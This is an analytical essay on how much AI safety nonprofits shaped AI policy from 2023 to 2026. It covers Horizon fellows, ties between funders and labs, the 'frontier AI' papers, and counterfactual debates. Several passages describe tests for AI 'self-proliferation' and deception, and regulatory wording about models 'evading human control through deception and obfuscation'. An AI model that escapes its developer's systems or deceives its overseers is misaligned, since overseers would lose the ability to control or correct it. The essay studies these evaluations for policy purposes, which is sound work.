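For the rules as a whole, the better evidence is timing and testimony. The Future of Life Institute objected to the gap in 2021, when the Commission saw no need to fill it, and was in contact with France before France acted. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who worked on the Act, told Politico that the institute's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had "legal and technical expertise". Zenner worked for the center-right and thought the institute sometimes worried too much about technology, so he had little reason to flatter it. *Risto Uuk*, a staff biography from the institute, says that Uuk "contributed to shaping" the rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, but it adds little evidence because an employer would probably write that however much he had contributed.

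The institute probably made a real difference in the first half of 2022, when the Council's draft replaced an exemption with a set of duties. But ALLAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others wanted the same change, and France might have made it without the institute. By 2023 the institute mattered less, because ChatGPT had given Parliament its own reasons to regulate foundation models.

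## People, money and ideas that nonprofits had supplied before 2023

Safety nonprofits may have influenced the policies of 2023 most through work they did before anyone began drafting those policies. They had spent years funding researchers, helping people into policy jobs and discussing advanced AI with the people who went on to run the labs. Records of meetings and lists of demands would show little of this influence.

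Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe this network from the outside. They argue that several groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach public debate by many routes. This makes indirect influence on policy plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues don't measure it, because they set out to explain how the community keeps going rather than how any one policy came about.

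*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, that make expert communities more persuasive: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the community can reach decision-makers, the policy field is coherent, officials are still at an early or technical stage, and the community is more credible and united than its competitors. After ChatGPT, AI met the first condition regardless of what the nonprofits did, but they could build access and credibility in advance.

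### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to a fellowship for people who wanted to work on AI or biosecurity policy. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy (2022) lists, two went to Congress, three to federal agencies, and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the program and then turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The second cohort had 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the EA Forum. Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host, and pays most of them $105,000 a year for one or two years.

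On 13 October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests.

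Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. Some host offices also played down the fellows' influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policies, and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

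These replies are only partly reassuring. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. But Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $11.8 million in 2023 grants from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and $140,000 from all other donors. Horizon could not easily have replaced Good Ventures' money, so its independence depended on its own rules and its funder's restraint.

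Congress made none of the AI policies of 2023, so the fellows in Congress could have done little to cause them, even if every fellow had pushed for the funder's views. The fellows in federal agencies were better placed to influence the executive order, but Bordelon did not connect any of them to its text. Many fellows did other work. One helped run a federal program for free Covid tests and masks, and another worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, the civil liberties group whose head testified alongside Matheny.

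The program was also fairly small. A similar one, TechCongress, aimed to place 24 technologists in Congress in 2023 alone, so some of the senators could probably have found another fellow. Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

Horizon may have had more effect on its fellows' careers. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation Founders Pledge wrote for donors, reports that every fellow interviewed for it felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But people tend to speak well of a program that paid them, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Any effect would mostly have come after 2023.

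Members of Congress who sympathized with concerns about AI did not always support a law. Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but a year later he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough and he "would need something beyond that to do legislation", according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

### The founding of the labs

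The ties between safety advocates and the labs are older. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute, an early safety nonprofit. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thought such companies should not exist, so he may have exaggerated. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces OpenAI's founding to the literature on existential risk.

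AI safety nonprofits and their funders also had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

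The labs with these ties warned governments about extinction. Meta, which had no comparable history, did not, and Clegg complained about the focus on safety. This contrast suggests that the labs' origins influenced what their chiefs told governments, but it is not conclusive, because Meta also gave its models away and so had more to lose from rules about dangerous models.

Such ties did not give the nonprofits control over the labs. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, more than 400 times what Open Philanthropy had given. The labs also disagreed on policy. Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licenses in June 2023 because the idea "looks like picking winners". The labs' shared background may explain why both talked about catastrophe, but not their disagreement over licenses.

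### "Frontier AI" and tests for dangerous capabilities

People had used "frontier" as a metaphor for technology long before 2023 (Schneier on Security, *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, 2024). Two papers in 2023 helped turn it into a policy term. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defined frontier models as models that are close to or beyond the average abilities of the most capable existing models, and that differ from other models in scale, design or behavior. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined them as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

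Staff from labs and nonprofits wrote both papers together. Of the May paper's 21 authors, 13 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four at safety nonprofits. Seven of the 21 were also among the July paper's 24 authors. These affiliations understate the mixing, because some of the May authors had moved between labs and nonprofits. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind had founded GovAI, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center had worked at OpenAI.

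The term spread quickly. Four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum within weeks of the July paper, and the British government renamed its taskforce in September. The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, which is closer to the May definition. But the American order refers to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU kept "general-purpose AI". The labs might also have popularised "frontier" without nonprofits' help, because it presented them as pioneers.

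Testing for dangerous capabilities was a more substantial idea. Existing tests mostly measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model was able to cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deception and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's systems and pays for its own computers. They wanted developers to use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it, and governments to require outside audits and consider formal reporting of results.

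This work began before the public alarm over GPT-4. Jade Leung and two others organised a workshop on such tests in February 2023, and ARC Evals tested both Anthropic's Claude and GPT-4 for self-proliferation before their wider release. The White House commitments, the order's reporting rule and the British institute all used the same basic approach. The nonprofits deserve only part of the credit. ARC Evals supplied the self-proliferation tests, but Google DeepMind led the May paper, and OpenAI ran its own tests of whether its models could help with cyberattacks and buying chemicals.

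### The July paper and the executive order

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licenses. In an appendix, they considered using a compute threshold to decide which models the rules would cover. They gave 10^26 operations as an example and estimated that reaching it would cost around $100 million or more, so a rule set there would spare small companies and universities.

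Matheny had already given Congress the same figure in June, so the July paper was not its first public source. The figure was evidently circulating among people who knew each other, which weakens the case that RAND alone supplied it. An official who heard 10^26 from RAND, GovAI and OpenAI might therefore have mistaken one opinion for three. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises a related worry in its discussion of Ahmed and colleagues' findings, which mentions the community's reliance on trust and the "outsized policy sway of a relatively small group".

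The wording of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is much better evidence of the paper's influence than the threshold is.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | Making it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, or nuclear ones |
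| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Persuasive and tailored to individuals | Not included |

Two people are unlikely to have come up with "through means of deception and obfuscation" separately, whereas any security official might have listed weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose the drafters had a 50% chance of using such similar words if they were working from the paper or a text based on it, and a 2% chance otherwise. The match would then provide about 14 decibels of evidence, enough to raise the probability that they drew on either from 50% to 96%. Those inputs are guesses. By similar reasoning, the match on 10^26 provided only about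 3.5 decibels. Unless both texts copied an earlier document, the paper almost certainly influenced the order's definition, directly or through someone else's draft.

The influence was on content, and it was limited, because the order left out the licenses that the paper had considered.

Nonprofits' share of this influence is also hard to determine. The paper credits three people with major contributions that included writing and research. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, while Leung and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI. Leung had previously worked at GovAI.

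### Selection or influence

If Leung wrote the phrase that ended up in the order, she did so as an OpenAI employee, but perhaps with ideas she had developed at a nonprofit, so either organization could be credited with it. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the heads of the labs. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei persuaded Sunak to take extinction seriously, and each had first encountered the idea through the early safety community, that could count as nonprofit influence or as lab influence.

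The chiefs' warnings to Sunak can be counted as nonprofit influence if nonprofits convinced the chiefs of the danger and they would otherwise have talked to him only about growth and jobs. That influence seems worth counting even though it took ten years and the chiefs had since become rich. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky and the contrast with Meta give this argument some support.

The first argument against crediting nonprofits is that a funder surrounded by people who share its views may have persuaded very few of them. Open Philanthropy funded people, such as Matheny, who already agreed with much of what it believed. Students who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship on it, and founders who think machines may surpass humans have an obvious reason to consider the consequences. Hinton came to fear that AI could cause human extinction after a career in universities and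 at Google, which suggests that watching the technology improve can be enough to convince someone.

The other objection concerns employment, since a Senate fellow works for a senator and a chief executive has investors. Altman had commercial reasons to want governments to trust him, whatever he had read when he was younger. When a lab's interests and its founders' beliefs both favor the same action, as they did in the meeting with Sunak, it is hard to tell which was responsible. Cases where they conflict are more informative, and the labs' refusal to give the British government their model weights suggests that they often put their interests ahead of their founders' beliefs.

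If Yudkowsky and others deserve credit for Altman's warnings because they helped to inspire OpenAI, they also deserve some credit for ChatGPT, and so for the public alarm that made governments want an AI policy. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on the field's donors, notes the tension between promoting safety and helping the leading labs to advance. By this reasoning, safety advocates may have had a very large influence on whether the policies of 2023 happened, but mostly by accident and partly by speeding up the AI development they feared.

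A narrower and more useful rule is to credit the nonprofits when their staff or grants produced something identifiable that the labs and officials probably would not have produced themselves. The self-proliferation tests qualify, and GovAI's share of the July paper probably does too. Horizon's placements don't, at least for 2023. The lab chiefs' beliefs might, but the main evidence is a joke on Twitter and a comparison with one other company.

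## What would have happened without the nonprofits

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, Matthew Barnett posted an essay on the EA Forum arguing that governments would regulate AI by default. One commenter replied that most of the safety movement's recent wins would never have happened without it. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what would have happened without the movement, which nobody could observe. Governments with little sympathy for safety nonprofits have since made their own AI policies, which provide a rough comparison.

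### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Many stories about AI catastrophe assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning no event after which everyone could agree it was time to act. In a 2011 debate, he pictured a small team building a dangerous AI in a basement, out of public view. If AI developed like that, governments would have nothing to react to.

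Barnett thought it would develop differently, and his argument has roughly three premises:

- AI's abilities improve noticeably over years, and companies release them widely, so people get to know the technology before it is at its most dangerous.
- People think ahead, often listen to well-informed experts, and naturally care about not being killed.
- Governments generally regulate a new technology that frightens people.

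He therefore expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved. He estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

Barnett's evidence was the events of 2023, including Biden's order, the British summit, the Senate hearing, the press coverage and the two open letters. They had all happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. He thought the timing "strongly suggests" that progress in language models had prompted them, more than any special effort by effective altruists.

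The timing is good evidence that the nonprofits' warnings were not enough by themselves. Nonprofits had been giving those warnings for years, but before ChatGPT governments wrote almost nothing about the most capable models. The French draft of May 2022 is the main exception. But the timing doesn't show that the nonprofits were unnecessary, because a policy that needed both public alarm and people with proposals ready would also have appeared soon after ChatGPT.

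Safety nonprofits organised both open letters on Barnett's list, so the letters aren't evidence of what society does without such groups.

Barnett claimed less in the essay than his critics sometimes assumed. He mostly used "default" to mean what would happen without *further* intervention by the movement, after the work it had already done. He also thought the movement could still improve the rules, and he urged effective altruists to work on making regulation thoughtful instead of on making it happen. His example of a bad rule was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with support from both American parties. It banned breaking digital locks even where the copying was legal, and may have discouraged research on cryptography.

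### The replies

The commenter who credited the movement with most of the recent wins gave little evidence. Another pointed to the huge amount of work people in the movement had put into these policies. The work was real, but people also work hard on policies that would have passed anyway.

Siebe Rozendal, replying to Barnett, suggested that the work could have mattered because effective altruists had made worries about extinction respectable, which made it easy for Bengio and Hinton to read the arguments and speak openly. This is plausible but hard to check. Ulrik Horn cited a ranking of think tanks that put the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, a much older British institute, on AI. Rozendal warned against relying on the ranking because some fairly obscure institutes also ranked high.

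A more useful reply compared countries. Chinese regulators wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, though safety nonprofits had much less influence there. The generative AI rules came with tests of models' outputs. Governments can evidently decide to regulate and test AI without being persuaded by people who fear extinction, though the Chinese tests did not focus on catastrophic risks. The same commenter thought that without the safety movement, Biden's order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

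China is an imperfect comparison. Its government regulates online speech heavily and would probably have wanted to control chatbots anyway. A Chinese standards committee had also warned in 2019 about algorithms that improve themselves, so some officials already knew of such ideas, perhaps from the same literature.

Sammy Martin defended Barnett by pointing out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models deceived their operators or copied themselves, although nobody had yet documented the kind of deception that safety researchers feared most. He took this as a sign that governments would handle such risks. But the plan fits better with the view that governments needed help from safety researchers, since officials had presumably got the idea from them, and Martin himself expected the institute to work with Apollo Research, a small group that specialised in testing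 for deception.

People still argue this way about newer policies. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* thought the Australian safety group Good Ancestors had probably contributed to the government's interest in opening an AI safety institute. But the government's statements mostly mentioned deepfake pornography and jobs, so the commenter suspected it might have happened anyway.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a success. China is good evidence for Barnett if any AI policy counts, but the reply to him is much stronger if the policy must take loss of control seriously, because the claim is then about the policy's content.

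### What funders and campaigners claimed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation with the most to take credit for, was fairly careful in describing its influence. Its chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that its grantees "contributed to many of the year's other big AI policy events", and named the British summit and the American order. He claimed only that they contributed, and he called the role of the foundation's funding "sometimes modest".

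Berger thought that without the foundation's work to develop the field, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act". He did not claim that they would never have acted, estimate how much slower they would have been, or say which policy he had in mind.

He left out the White House commitments and the EU's rules. Leaving out the EU is unsurprising, since the Future of Life Institute did much of the nonprofits' work there and had its own endowment.

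Berger said the foundation was "surprised by the degree of public interest" in AI. A funder that had spent years trying to create public alarm would hardly have been surprised. The post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* complains that before the spring of 2023 the movement had no plans for persuading the wider public, though it accepts that people had tried hard to reach experts in related fields.

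Open Philanthropy had less need to impress donors than most charities do, because Moskovitz was its main funder. By March 2024, critics were also accusing it of undue influence, which gave it a reason to sound modest. Its statement is therefore better evidence than a typical annual report, but it gives no evidence about any particular decision.

A less careful roundup of effective altruism's achievements, posted at the end of 2023, presented the year's policies as following from the extinction statement, even though one of them, the British taskforce, came before it. The roundup also credited campaigners outright with the EU's rules for models that pose systemic risk, which is too strong. Nonprofits had asked for such rules, but the rules more likely survived because of Parliament.

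### What opponents claimed

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much larger claim in November 2025. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks was not writing about the policies of 2023 in particular. But if he was right, the nonprofits caused the alarm that governments were responding to, and so strongly influenced whether those policies happened.

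His figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimated that these donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk. That total includes technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on publicity. Her work is good evidence that a few people fund most of the field, which Horizon's accounts also suggest, but much weaker evidence that the groups act together or that they changed anyone's mind.

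Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways, including how freely people can criticise official policy, so the gap is very weak evidence of American donors' influence.

Other evidence counts against him. Monmouth had already found widespread worry about AI in 2015, the year Open Philanthropy began funding work on it. Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to motivate people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. Extinction moved them least, with a score of 14 out of 100. The trial took place in another country three years later, and it measured willingness to act rather than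 worry. Still, if safety groups had manufactured distrust of AI, we would expect people to care most about the danger those groups discuss most. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs.

Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible, and an official can more easily dismiss public concern if someone has paid for it. He therefore had as much reason to exaggerate the nonprofits' power as their fundraisers did.

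The AI Now Institute argued that the nonprofits' concern about extinction had often displaced action on the harms companies were already causing, and had drawn governments closer to the industry. If so, governments might have made stricter rules on discrimination or corporate power without the safety movement. This is plausible for the Bletchley summit, which had a short agenda, but less convincing for Biden's order, which was mostly about subjects other than extinction.

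### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Between 2023 and early 2025, models improved a great deal while governments lost interest in restricting them. This counts against Barnett's view, because he had expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable. It also counts against the view that the nonprofits were powerful, because they were still there and could not prevent it. Harrison Durland came closest to predicting it in his reply to Barnett, where he worried that governments would delay or weaken their plans and move on to the next crisis.

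The labs changed their positions first. The AI Now Institute recounts that fifteen months after Altman asked the Senate for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review on the largest developers. Anthropic opposed an early version, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, which passed the legislature but was vetoed by the governor.

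The labs' resistance to SB 1047 suggests that they had supported the policies of 2023 partly because those policies required little of them. It also suggests that nonprofits could get a strict bill fairly far but could not get it enacted when most of the industry opposed it. However, SB 1047 would have been a binding state law, and the companies had more money at stake by then. The labs might have fought the same bill in 2023.

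Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Polls had shown steady public support for regulation, so this fits the view that an administration's own plans decide what happens. But it is almost no evidence of who had persuaded Biden, because Trump revoked the parts on civil rights and workers along with section 4, and new presidents routinely cancel their rivals' orders.

In 2025, Britain and America both dropped "safety" from the names of their safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but both kept testing models. The new names suggest that officials wanted tests for cyberattacks and weapons for their own reasons, and valued the safety movement's vocabulary less. But both countries had changed governing parties, and keeping an institute that already has staff and equipment is easier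 than creating one. So the institutes' survival doesn't show that governments would have set them up without outside advice.

The summits also changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron promoted French nuclear power for AI with "plug, baby, plug". The technology was more dangerous than at the time of Bletchley, but the host was more interested in investment. This supports the view that Bletchley focused on safety largely because of Sunak and the people around him. It doesn't settle whether nonprofits, labs or his own judgment had influenced Sunak.

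### American policy in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. The Trump administration then drafted an order under which companies could submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order. On 21 May Trump postponed the signing at the last minute, after calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

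Trump signed a revised version of the executive order 12 days later. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described it as narrower and reported that Sacks had secured a shorter testing period and kept the system voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two versions nearly identical. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the two notable differences were that the government got up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 and that the Secretary of Commerce gained a role. So the campaign against the order changed its content and delayed it a little, but did not stop it.

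The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from Biden's in ways that help to separate the question of whether an order is issued from the question of what it contains.

| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations, until Commerce wrote its own criteria | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates, using classified tests |
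| Dangers that define them | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers must do | Report their training plans, security and test results | Nothing, though they may offer early access |
| Licences | Not included | The section on models says it authorises none |

This is the best evidence for Barnett on whether the policies would have occurred without the nonprofits. The administration had revoked Biden's order, and its AI adviser had accused safety groups of a plot, yet it arranged to test models before release once one of them looked dangerous. Safety nonprofits are very unlikely to have persuaded it to do so.

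Nonprofits were active, though. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for mandatory tests, and the day after the postponement it published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. A conservative group called Humans First had also organised an open letter asking for tests, signed by more than 60 Trump supporters, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

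The order also depended partly on what governments had done in 2023. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test developers' models, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Biden administration had set up this process to mirror institutes abroad. If nonprofits helped create those institutes, they also had a small indirect influence on Trump's policy.

The order's content supports the reply to Barnett. It covers hacking but not models that deceive people or escape human control, which is roughly what we would expect if governments respond to visible dangers by themselves but need outside experts to tell them about less visible ones. However, Mythos frightened officials because of its hacking abilities, so any order written that month would probably have concentrated on hacking.

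The companies were inconsistent too. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Musk, who ran xAI, lobbied against the order that same month. He may have been willing to accept tests that his company could later refuse, but not an order that a future president could make mandatory. Kahn reports that Sacks feared a future president might do this.

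In September, Trump obtained his own voluntary commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised independent audits and "robust internal controls". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

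Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. In December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there were further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The July 2023 commitments set no such deadlines.

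A later president with no interest in pleasing the nonprofits got a similar agreement, in some respects a firmer one. This makes it more likely that the White House would have obtained some commitments in 2023 without them. But he had the earlier agreement to copy, and the labs had spent three years working with outside testers, some from safety nonprofits.

Voluntary testing has become harder for outsiders to follow. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished the framework in August but not published it. Trump has also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials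 had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### The EU's rules

Of the four policies, only the EU's rules for general-purpose models are binding and have survived. Under the Act's timetable, developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. The political mood had changed by then. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the Commission had dropped a planned law on liability for AI, and that officials were under growing pressure to apply existing laws flexibly without changing their wording.

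How long a rule lasted affects how much the nonprofits' influence on it mattered. The 10^26 reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, so whoever wrote it had only a brief effect on American law. If the Future of Life Institute helped to put duties on model developers into the French draft of 2022, it influenced a law that still applies. But how long a rule lasted is weak evidence of who caused it, since a statute is much harder to undo than an executive order.
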